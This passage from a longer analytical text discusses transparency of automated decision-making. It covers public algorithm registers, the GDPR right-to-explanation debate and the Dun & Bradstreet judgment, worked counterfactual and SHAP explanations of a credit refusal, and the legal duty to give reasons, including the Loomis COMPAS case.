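Publication also has a drawback that disclosure to regulators lacks, because the people a system is meant to catch can read what is published. Staff at the Dutch competition and consumer regulator told NL Digital Government, a government website, that the regulator describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms for this reason. Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that the fear of "gaming" is often overstated. If an important system fails once people know its logic, they say, it may already depend too much on secrecy. A prisoner who takes courses to improve a parole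 score may benefit from the courses anyway. This argument is weaker for fraud checks, where a claimant who knows which mismatch triggers a flag can remove the mismatch and keep the money.

### Three sources of opacity

Each of these disclosures addresses a different reason why people cannot see how a system works. Jenna Burrell distinguished three such reasons in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016).

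Burrell describes three sources of opacity in automated systems. The simplest is secrecy, where a company or state body knows how its system works but chooses not to tell, to protect a product or prevent evasion. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code or a statistical model. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models, which prevent even specialists from understanding them. One of her examples is a neural network, a model made of many layers of weighted sums, that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into such steps.

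Compulsory disclosure works well against secrecy, but it helps people without technical knowledge only if someone explains the content in terms they can understand. Plain-language notices and the instructions to deployers serve this purpose. Publishing a system's full code would end the secrecy but would not address the other two sources of opacity.

When a model is too complex to understand, people need information about it that is simpler than the model itself. Edwards and Veale call this a model-centric explanation, which gives everyone the same account of the system. It can include the model's purpose and type, a summary of its training data, its error rates for different groups, how the developer tested it, and a simplified version of its logic. The simplified logic is always incomplete, because a version that gave identical results could replace the original. Error rates do not have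 this problem, and a regulator can check them without understanding the model's weights. The alternatives are to use a simpler model from the start or to explain one decision at a time.

| Audience | Main provisions | Content | Opacity it reduces | Opacity it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14; AI Act, Article 26(11) | That software decides or assists; under the GDPR, also its general logic and consequences | Secrecy about the system's use; literacy, if the wording is plain | Complexity |
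| Deployers | AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, risks, oversight measures | Secrecy between provider and deployer; literacy | Complexity, in part |
| Regulators | AI Act technical documentation; GDPR impact assessment | Design, data, tests and, in some cases, source code | Secrecy; complexity, through testing | Literacy, if the authority lacks specialists |
| General public | EU database; registers; Australian privacy policies | Existence, purpose and broad description of systems | Secrecy about existence | Literacy and complexity |

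Larsson and Heintz add two problems to Burrell's list. The trade in personal data obscures where a system's inputs came from, and the personalisation of results makes it hard for a regulator to compare how a system treated different people. Disclosing the model would not solve either problem.

### From disclosure to better decisions

Transparency can make organisations accountable only if four conditions hold. The disclosure must reach people with an interest in the decision, they must understand it, and they must be able to act on it. The organisation must then behave differently, either because someone challenged it or because it expects a challenge. If any condition fails, one can still argue that organisations owe people the truth about how they are judged, but not that disclosure improves the decisions.

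Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limitations of transparency, most of which bear on one of these premises. Its underlying objection is that seeing a system is not the same as knowing how it works or being able to govern it. The paper favours holding the whole arrangement of people and machines to account over looking inside the software.

### What public registers contain and who reads them

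The Netherlands has one of the best-documented registers. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the national Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 to 1,450 descriptions of algorithms (40%) and from 471 to 513 participating organisations (9%), so most of the new descriptions probably came from bodies that had already joined. The interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions in 2026, according to NL Digital Government. The register added about 21 descriptions a month from February to June, and at that pace it would end the year just short of the target.

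These totals don't show how complete the register is, because nobody has published a count of all the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use. However, when the register reached about 1,000 entries, the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of the municipalities and more than three-quarters of the independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*.

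Register entries can also be incomplete. In a student thesis of 2022–23, Janssen found that 54% of the values in the early register were empty, that the language of 33% of the entries was too difficult for an average citizen, and that organisations had correctly filled in only 15% of the fields that call for a set type of data. The register has changed since then, but some entries still have gaps, even in Amsterdam, which the data protection authority praised as a leader. One of the city's entries, on enforcing parking limits, is classed as "impactful" and in use, yet its impact assessment field is blank, so readers cannot tell whether the city did an assessment.

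There is less evidence on who reads the registers. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people from Dutch public bodies that publish entries and from the registers' main users, which the study identifies as oversight authorities and watchdog groups. The public bodies disclosed information selectively. The study did not survey ordinary citizens, so it cannot show how many of them look at a register. However, the choice of interviewees suggests that professionals are the more important readers.

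Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, report a similar pattern for the 2050 Calculator, a British model of energy use and emissions. The government published the model in full, but its developers noticed that very few people opened the documentation. This was the developers' impression, not a count of visitors. People also have a stronger personal motive to study a system that decides on their benefits than one that forecasts emissions.

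### Whether readers can understand and act

Kemper and Kolkman's fieldwork, which covered eight models over two and a half years, also casts doubt on the second premise. A developer of Pensim2, a British government model, told Kolkman that they knew how its parameters worked in the spreadsheets but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. If people who work on a model daily know only parts of it, outsiders will not fully understand it from the documentation. Expert review has limits too, because the US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was qualified to do so by its use of the same kind of model and was therefore unlikely to question that approach.

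Ananny and Crawford add that organisations can hide important facts in a large volume of disclosed material, and that a disclosure becomes outdated as the system changes. The AI Act partly addresses the second problem by requiring providers to keep their documentation up to date. A more general reply is that partial understanding can still be useful. A job applicant who learns that a tool penalises career breaks can object to that without knowing how much weight it gives them.

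Edwards and Veale criticise the third premise. A right to information helps only those who use it, and most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to do so. Even a well-informed person may be unable to change anything. Legislators who rely on such rights risk what Edwards and Veale call a "transparency fallacy", which they later defined in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) as "an illusion of remedy". They compare it with online consent, where the law treats people as having chosen when they tick a box under terms they have not read. Ananny and Crawford likewise object that transparency can put the burden of finding and interpreting information on individuals.

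The comparison with consent is only partly convincing. Consent can make data processing lawful, whereas a bank that has sent a perfect notice still breaks the law if its automated refusals meet none of the exceptions in Article 22(2). A right can also have wide effects when few people use it. OQ's request to SCHUFA led to a ruling that affects every credit agency in the EU, and a handful of drivers obtained the Amsterdam judgment against Uber.

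Such cases work less well against discrimination. A woman whom a hiring tool ranks low sees only her own result and cannot know whether the tool ranks women low in general. Edwards and Veale stress that the rights belong to individuals while the harms fall on groups. They propose letting regulators and campaign groups examine systems as a whole, with individual rights keeping "a firm place in the toolbox". Their argument therefore counts heavily against relying on notices to affected people, but much less against technical documentation. Their proposal assumes that the regulators exist and have specialists, and in 2026 many EU member states had not yet set up their AI authorities.

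### Whether organisations change

Disclosure may also change little if an organisation can ignore the publicity. Ananny and Crawford describe such transparency as "disconnected from power". A borrower who dislikes SCHUFA's methods, for example, cannot take their credit history elsewhere. Smith argues that the usual remedy treats a question of power as a lack of information. An explanation of why an algorithm refused someone benefits can satisfy a formal duty while leaving out the commercial interests and data sources behind the system. If several companies and agencies built the system together, it may also be unclear whom to hold responsible.

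Openness may even reduce scrutiny. The developers of the 2050 Calculator felt that people contested its results less because the government had published the model. Readers seem to have taken publication as a sign that someone else had checked the model. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that there is no accountability without a "critical audience", people able and willing to examine what an organisation discloses.

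The best evidence on the other side is Nieuwenhuizen's finding that registers can discipline the organisations that fill them in, because a municipality has to find out which algorithms it uses and who is responsible for them before it can write an entry. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal register, also raises the possibility that registers improve awareness inside public bodies, although it argues that they do not yet provide enough transparency for accountability. If this effect is real, an organisation may improve its practice even if no citizen ever reads the entry, so the chain of premises is not the only route from disclosure to better decisions.

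The evidence for the effect comes largely from interviews, some with staff of the bodies concerned, who have reason to describe their paperwork as worthwhile. An internal inventory might have the same effect, but a public register also lets outsiders see what is missing. Because there was a common list to check, the Dutch data protection authority could report which municipalities had registered nothing and how few entries had a rights assessment. It later called for a legal duty to register.

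## Explaining an individual decision

Register entries and privacy notices describe a system in general, but someone who has just been refused a bank loan wants to know why their own application failed and whether they can do anything about it. Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed for years over whether the GDPR entitles people to such an answer. The EU's highest court largely settled the question in February 2025.

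### One refusal, several true explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves everyone who reaches 60 points:

points = 20 + 10 × (years at the address) + (monthly income in € ÷ 100) − 15 × (missed payments)

An applicant has lived at her address for 2 years, earns €2,800 a month and has missed one payment. She gets 20 + 20 + 28 − 15 = 53 points, so the bank refuses her.

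The bank could give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, use the example of an applicant who would have got the loan after five years in work. The bank could also give her an attribution, which states how much each fact contributed to the result. An attribution needs a reference point, here the average applicant, who has 4 years at the address, an income of €2,800 and no missed payments, and so scores 88. For a formula like this one, each contribution is the fact's weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average value:

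- years at the address: 10 × (2 − 4) = −20
- monthly income: (2,800 − 2,800) ÷ 100 = 0
- missed payments: −15 × (1 − 0) = −15

The contributions add up to −35, which is the gap between 88 and 53.

| Explanation | Check | Challenge it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "You would have got the loan without the missed payment." | 20 + 20 + 28 = 68 | The payment was on time, or the record belongs to someone else. |
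| "You would have got the loan with one more year at your address." | 20 + 30 + 28 − 15 = 63 | The bank has the wrong moving date, or time at an address is a poor sign of whether people repay. |
| "You would have got the loan with €700 more monthly income." | 20 + 20 + 35 − 15 = 60 | The bank left out income from a second job. |
| "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 20 points for your address and 15 for the missed payment." | 88 − 20 − 15 = 53 | The formula gives the address too much weight, which may disadvantage recent immigrants. |

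All four statements are true, although income has no role in the attribution and is decisive in the third counterfactual. Her income is average, so it does not explain why she scored below the average applicant, but a higher income would still have lifted her over the cut-off.

The attribution also changes with the reference point. If the reference is an applicant with 3 years at the address, €4,000 a month and no missed payments, who scores 90, she loses 10 points for the address, 12 for income and 15 for the missed payment. The missed payment is now the largest factor, though neither the formula nor her file has changed. The table lists only three of the possible counterfactuals. Another is living at the address for half a year longer and earning €200 more.

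The bank can therefore influence her response without telling her anything false. If it mentions only her income, she will probably look for a missing payslip and never ask why her address affected the decision.

With a learned model, the bank needs software to produce these statements. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, calculates what each fact adds by averaging its effect over all possible orders of adding the facts. For counterfactuals, a program called DiCE searches for small changes to the applicant's data that reverse the result.

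### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The dispute concerns the wording of a few GDPR provisions. Article 22(3) gives a person at least the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Recital 71 adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Articles 13 and 14 require privacy notices to include "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 15 lets a person request the same information.

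In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told computer scientists that the GDPR would in effect let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They gave little support for this claim. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) notes that the first version of their paper relied on Recital 71 and a later one on Articles 13 and 14, and that neither version discussed the identical words in Article 15.

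Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) gave the best-known reply in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. In the credit example, the bank would give the first by describing which facts its formula uses, and the second by showing the applicant how she got 53 points. They noted that only the general explanation is possible before a decision, then searched three parts of the GDPR for a duty to explain specific decisions.

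Article 22(3) does not mention explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are not binding. The drafting history suggests that the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed including a right to an explanation in the article, the Council's 2014 draft moved it to a recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and her co-authors added that it would be unfair to fine controllers for breaching a duty that no article clearly states.

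This argument is strong for Article 22(3), but it does not rule the right out entirely. The article requires "suitable measures" and introduces its list with "at least", so a court could add an explanation to the list, as Wachter and colleagues accepted. The drafting history is also little evidence of what the legislators meant by "meaningful information" in Article 15.

They argue that the notice required by Articles 13 and 14 normally precedes the decision and so cannot explain it. However, an automated decision could be made before the notice, within the month that Article 14 allows for giving it.

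The timing argument does not work for Article 15, because a person can make a request after a refusal. Wachter and her co-authors relied instead on how member states and courts had applied the similar right in the 1995 Directive. They concluded that Article 15 gives people only a right to a general account of the system, which they called a "right to be informed".

Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 does not itself contain a right to explanation but found one in Articles 13 to 15. In their view, information is meaningful only if it is meaningful to the person concerned, who usually has no technical training. The test should be what that person can do with the information, such as contest a decision. At a minimum, the information should let them exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, an applicant should understand a refusal well enough to judge whether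 she has a discrimination claim. They otherwise wanted the requirement to be flexible, because a fixed format could prevent the use of complex models that controllers can explain in some other way.

They also criticized the distinction between the system and the decision. Trained models generally give the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model, together with a person's data, determines the decision. In the credit example, for instance, an applicant who has the formula can work out the 53 points herself.

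However, this argument does not show that every account of a system explains its decisions. Accounts are rarely complete, and Selbst and Powles did not claim that the GDPR requires complete ones. The bank could truthfully say that it considers address, income and payment history without explaining the refusal. Selbst and Powles replied that a list of facts without weights is "not much of an explanation". The dispute therefore depends on the purpose of the information. A list may be enough if people only need to know what happens to their data, but not if they need to challenge the result.

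In the same year, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued that the GDPR contains a "right to legibility", meaning that people must be able to both see and understand how a system processes their data. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and took "logic" to cover both how a system is built and how the controller uses it. On this broader reading, the bank would also have to explain the role of the 53 points in its lending.

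Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with Chris Russell on *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed a way to avoid some of these difficulties. They maintained that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation and that complex models are hard to explain in any case. They argued that counterfactuals can help people understand and contest decisions without revealing a model's internal logic. This brought the two sides closer in practice, because a counterfactual explains a specific decision and gives people something to act on, as Selbst and Powles wanted.

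### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court and argued that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15, because CK could not understand how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

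That ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna judges noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. They appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer. The judges then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information Article 15 required.

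The Court held that people subject to a solely automated decision have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach that result.

The Court began with the word "meaningful". The GDPR's language versions use words that variously mean useful, relevant, important and intelligible, and the Court treated these as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, noting that people cannot properly express their view or contest a decision under Article 22(3) if they do not understand the reasons for it. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15(1)(h).

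The Court's position is close to Selbst and Powles's on both the provision and the purpose of the right. Wachter and her co-authors were right that Article 22(3) does not list an explanation, but their limit on Article 15 no longer holds, because the Court read that article to cover the result of the decision. The right is narrow because it depends on Article 22(1). After SCHUFA, however, a credit agency's score can itself be a decision under Article 22(1), so a person may be able to request the explanation from the agency.

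### Why disclosing the algorithm is not enough

In the Court's view, a controller does not satisfy Article 15 just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to be an explanation. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used in the decision, and the controller cannot avoid explaining it by pointing to the system's complexity. A bank that uses a large neural network must therefore give the same kind of explanation as a bank that uses a short formula. Selbst and Powles had accepted that controllers may not use a technology that cannot meet the legal requirements.

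The credit formula may be a borderline case. It has four terms, and many applicants could follow it if the bank stated it in words. The Court rejected complex formulas because they are hard to understand, so a short one with the applicant's own figures filled in could probably pass.

For profiling like CK's, the Court said the Vienna judges could accept information about the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Such information is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. It did not specify how many counterfactuals a controller must give or who chooses them.

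The rest of the judgment limits that choice to some extent. The Court's test requires the bank to tell the applicant that it used her address and payment history, so it cannot tell her only that €700 more income would have got her the loan. But the bank could list all three facts and still choose the counterfactual it finds easiest to defend. A court that took the purpose of the right seriously would probably want more than one counterfactual.

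CK discovered the error in the information she was given only because it contradicted the refusal. The Court held that if the Vienna judges confirmed the discrepancy, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result. But it did not make the expert's list a general requirement. Article 15 also gives people access to the data held about them, which lets them check whether the data is accurate but not whether the explanation matches the model. A false but plausible explanation could therefore go unnoticed.

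### How a court or authority weighs trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the relevant trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights in a bank's automated decision system could meet this definition. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets but adds that this protection should not be a reason to withhold all information.

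The Court therefore required a controller that considers part of an explanation secret to give that part to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It can allow full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person needs for an effective remedy. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have.

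Austrian law excluded access as a rule if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

In the credit example, the bank could show the authority its formula and give the applicant only a list of the facts it used and several counterfactuals. The authority could then test each counterfactual by recalculating the score, which the applicant cannot do herself. This would protect most of the secret and address the risk of a false explanation. However, the judgment requires a controller to send the authority information only if the controller claims secrecy, so the authority may have no reason to check if the bank gives an inaccurate explanation without making that claim.

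Exact counterfactuals can also reveal part of a secret. If the applicant learns that the smallest sufficient change is either €700 more monthly income or 0.7 more years at the address, she can infer that one year counts as much as €1,000 of monthly income. If she also knows that she had 53 points and needed 60, she can work out the weight of each fact. The bank could make this harder by rounding the figures, for example to "one more year", but the explanation would then be less precise. The authority decides how much rounding to accept.

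### The newer rights in the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 18(8) of the recast Consumer Credit Directive state rights to an explanation in their main text, so the argument over recitals does not affect them. Neither right requires the decision to be solely automated.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
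|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including some scores by outside agencies | Decision that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), with such effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
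| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result | Role of the system in the decision-making procedure and main elements of the decision | The assessment itself, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision |
| Duty-holder | Controller, which may be the credit agency | Deployer | Lender, under national law |

The triggers differ most if a clerk at the bank reads the file carefully and treats the 53 points as one consideration among others. Article 15(1)(h) then no longer requires an explanation of the refusal, because the decision is not solely automated. The applicant can still use Article 18(8) because the assessment involved automated processing, and she could do so even if the bank had approved the loan.

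Article 86 applies regardless of how much the clerk contributes, but it probably does not cover this formula, because people wrote its rules by hand. It could apply if the bank had learned the weights from past loans, though she probably could not rely on it before December 2027. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will mainly be used for decisions that the GDPR's right does not cover, such as a recruiter's choice that follows a hiring tool's ranking.

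Article 86 requires less than it appears to. If the 53 points came from an outside agency, the bank might satisfy the article by telling the applicant that it used the agency's score and refused her because the score was below 60. That would explain the bank's decision but not the score, which is what she would want to contest.

The Consumer Credit Directive requires more from the bank, because the explanation must include the logic of the automated processing. A lender that buys scores usually does not know that logic, as in SCHUFA, so it will need a contract that obliges the agency to supply the explanation. The applicant may also be able to ask the agency for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, but only if the bank drew strongly on the score.

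Article 18(8) also entitles her to state her view to the lender and to request a review of the assessment and the decision, so she can act on the explanation. However, the Directive covers only consumer credit. It probably would not have helped CK, because it does not treat a contract for continuing services paid in instalments as credit.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

The Court left national judges to decide whether a given explanation is intelligible. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed typical output from explanation software to experts on data protection law. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

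The study used a fictional bank that refuses credit if a model predicts high risk. The researchers trained the model, a random forest that combines the results of many decision trees, on German credit data. It was right in about 82% of test cases. Participants took the role of the bank's internal legal consultant and judged whether the explanations would serve an ordinary customer.

All participants saw a SHAP chart of which facts mattered most across all customers, and two of three explanations of the individual refusal, chosen at random. The three were a SHAP attribution, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE, a method that gives the rule that led to the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval. Participants judged each type once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had classed wrongly.

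Most participants found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They rated the general chart worst and considered it unsuitable for contesting a decision. Participants were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the individual SHAP attribution to contest the refusal, and several found its plots confusing and would have preferred plain text. Opinions on the LORE rules varied widely.

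The counterfactuals did somewhat better. A small majority thought that customers could use them to contest a refusal, but participants did not think they were adequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant thought the explanation would make a customer happy because it showed how to improve their creditworthiness, but found that it did not help in assessing the risk of discrimination. Such an explanation does not meet Selbst and Powles's minimum standard, which includes recognising a discrimination claim.

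The judgments did not clearly depend on whether the model had classed the customer correctly. One participant said they needed to know how the model worked whatever the result. This is reasonable for a lawyer checking a bank's general practice, but it leaves open whether the explanations would help a wrongly refused customer discover the error.

Only four participants saw the LORE rules and six saw the counterfactuals, so one or two opinions matter a lot in these comparisons. The study also tested experts, not borrowers, and assumed the bank's explanations accurately described its model. State and colleagues did not claim the results apply generally. The complaints about plots are the most useful finding, because if specialists in data protection law struggle with a chart, an ordinary customer is unlikely to find it intelligible.

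### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared a larger set of methods without testing their output on readers. They collected 30 surveys that together mention over 100 methods, focused on methods that appear in at least ten of the surveys, and scored ten methods, all of which work with any kind of model.

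They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness concerns whether an explanation names the facts that influenced the model, without adding irrelevant ones or omitting relevant ones. Robustness concerns whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether someone could manipulate them. Complexity concerns how short and how detailed an explanation is. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the authors then checked them against published research and changed every one.

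A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, an explanation must address a single decision after it is made. It must be short, faithful and stable, and must partly resist manipulation, but need not cover the model's full reasoning. The team averaged the ratings within each group, giving partial requirements half weight, and then averaged the groups to get a score between 0 and 1.

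SHAP scored highest for Article 86 at 0.80, followed by Anchors (0.68), which produces short if-then rules, and RuleSHAP (0.67), which uses SHAP to select rules. Applying the same formula to the published ratings also gives DiCE 0.67. DiCE rates well for faithfulness and brevity but gets the lowest rating for stability, because its search can produce different counterfactuals each time. For the applicant with 53 points, one run might produce a counterfactual about her missed payment and the next might produce one about her income.

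SHAP also ranked first for the provisions on instructions to deployers and technical documentation. The rankings stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings themselves, which are matters of judgment and only compare the methods with one another. They stress that the scores do not prove compliance. The legal requirements behind the scores are also their own interpretation, since Article 86 does not mention stability or brevity.

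SHAP's full marks on the two faithfulness ratings relevant to Article 86 are open to dispute. The authors justify them for exact calculations but accept that faster approximations can be less faithful. Fresz and colleagues point out that methods like SHAP that rely on sampling do not necessarily describe the model correctly, and conclude that current methods do not fully meet legal requirements, especially on correctness. A bank that uses an approximation should therefore check it against the model before giving the result to an applicant.

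The two studies also differ on SHAP, which scored highest in one but confused several experts in the other, because they measured different things. Sovrano and colleagues rated the information a method extracts and deliberately left out how a bank would present it, whereas the legal experts reacted largely to the presentation. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP to find the reasons and then adding counterfactuals or simple rules for readers who need a shorter explanation. The bank would then have to make sure the two explanations agree. In the credit example, SHAP gives income a contribution of zero while a correct counterfactual requires the applicant to earn €700 more, so she would need a sentence explaining why both are true.

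## Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of an automated decision identifies what produced the output, such as the data, the rule or model, and the weight of each fact. A justification gives the reasons that make the decision lawful. It identifies the legal rule and shows that the facts satisfy it and that the decider had the power to apply it. A bank can therefore explain exactly how it calculated a loan applicant's score without showing that it had the right to refuse her.

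### How the two come apart

Suppose a statute lets a city stop someone's housing benefit after 60 days abroad, but a programmer enters 30 days by mistake. The software stops a claimant's benefit and prints "41 days abroad, limit 30 days". The explanation is complete and anyone can follow it, but the decision is unlawful because 41 days is within the statutory limit. Even a decision that applied the correct limit would be unlawful if the statute gave the power to decide to another authority.

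In the reverse case, a tax office uses a neural network to choose returns for inspection. The network picks a landlord's return, and nobody can work out why. An inspector then finds €9,000 of undeclared rent in the landlord's bank statements and demands the tax. The demand is justified because it rests on the statements and the tax code. This doesn't settle whether the office was right to inspect this landlord. If the network mostly picks people of one nationality, the selection may be discriminatory even if every demand that follows is correct.

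The office might defend the selection by showing that the network finds undeclared income more often than its staff do. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) accepts this kind of argument in medicine, where regulators approve a drug after successful trials even if nobody knows how it works. He argues that legal decisions are different because they require an assessment of the individual case, not a forecast from similar ones. He says opacity can lead to inferior decisions because nobody can check them, can hide impermissible grounds such as race, and can make a decision illegitimate where the process matters as much as the result. A high success rate answers only the first concern. It may justify opening the landlord's file, but not demanding tax from a landlord whose statements are in order.

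### The duty to give reasons

Public authorities must justify their decisions to the people affected, whether or not they use software. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and the Court of Justice applies a similar duty to national authorities as a general principle of EU law. The reasons must be sufficient for the person to decide whether to challenge the decision and for a court to review it.

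Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that these older duties can govern automated decisions if authorities meet them both in the law that authorises the system and in the reasons for each decision.

Their argument on the legal basis starts from Article 52(1) of the Charter, under which only a law can limit fundamental rights. When Poland challenged EU copyright rules that led platforms to filter uploads, the Court of Justice held that such a law needs clear and precise rules, especially where an automated process interferes with the right. Galetta and Hofmann add that program code is not law, because people must be able to find the limits on their rights in officially published sources. The legislation must therefore determine which data the system may use and how it balances competing interests, so the city in the example could not leave its programmer to set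 the limit on days abroad.

A detailed legal basis is difficult to write for learned models. In a 2022 ruling on a Belgian law on airline passenger records, the Court of Justice held that the requirement for predetermined criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change those criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann say this passage is arguably a side remark and read it as excluding only systems that humans cannot review. On that reading, an authority could train a model, stop it from changing and have officials check it before use. However, a legislator could not have written down the criteria of even a fixed model with millions of weights, so the requirement for a detailed legal basis may exclude more systems than their reading of the judgment does.

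For each decision, Galetta and Hofmann want the authority to disclose that it used an automated tool, what information it considered, how the system processed that information and how the output influenced the result. They derive much of this from the duty of care, which requires authorities to base decisions on the most complete, accurate and reliable information possible. The housing claimant's letter would list the travel records, the dates and the limit, so she could spot an entry belonging to someone else. The system would have to log this information as it runs.

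Since 2016, French administrative law has let people ask for an algorithm's criteria and weights. Galetta and Hofmann consider the early experience unpromising because such descriptions of the system as a whole may do little to help someone understand their own case. They also warn against software that reconstructs reasons from a finished output, since it may give legitimate grounds that differ from the considerations that produced the result.

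Galetta and Hofmann's standard deals better with wrong data than with wrong weighting. They want authorities to show how they weighted the information, but accept that this is in principle impossible for deep learning. An authority that uses such a model could give full reasons only if an official reached the decision on grounds other than the model's output. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted a similar solution for criminal sentencing.

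### Rulings from four countries

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the offender with a larger group. All three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the program's weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information used to sentence him.

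In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could verify the 21 answers about his record in his COMPAS report and use other evidence to dispute the scores. Judges may consider COMPAS, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report must warn the judge of COMPAS's limits. One is that its weights are secret, and another is that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

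The ruling requires a justification of the sentence but not an explanation of the score. As with the tax inspector's demand, the decision must rest on grounds that the person can dispute. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned the scores. Even so, a judge who has seen three high scores cannot easily know what he would have done without them. The other factors could have supported many different sentences up to the maximum of seventeen and a half years, and the scores may have influenced the choice among them.

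Secrecy also weakened the court's reasoning. The parties disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and they could not settle this because the method was secret. The majority still concluded that the program's use of gender promoted accuracy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem and criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe.

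In May 2018 a group of French senators, rather than an individual claimant, challenged a data protection bill that allowed public authorities to fully automate individual decisions. They feared that authorities would hand their powers to algorithms that set their own rules. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the provision in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) because it allowed authorities to apply only rules and criteria defined in advance.

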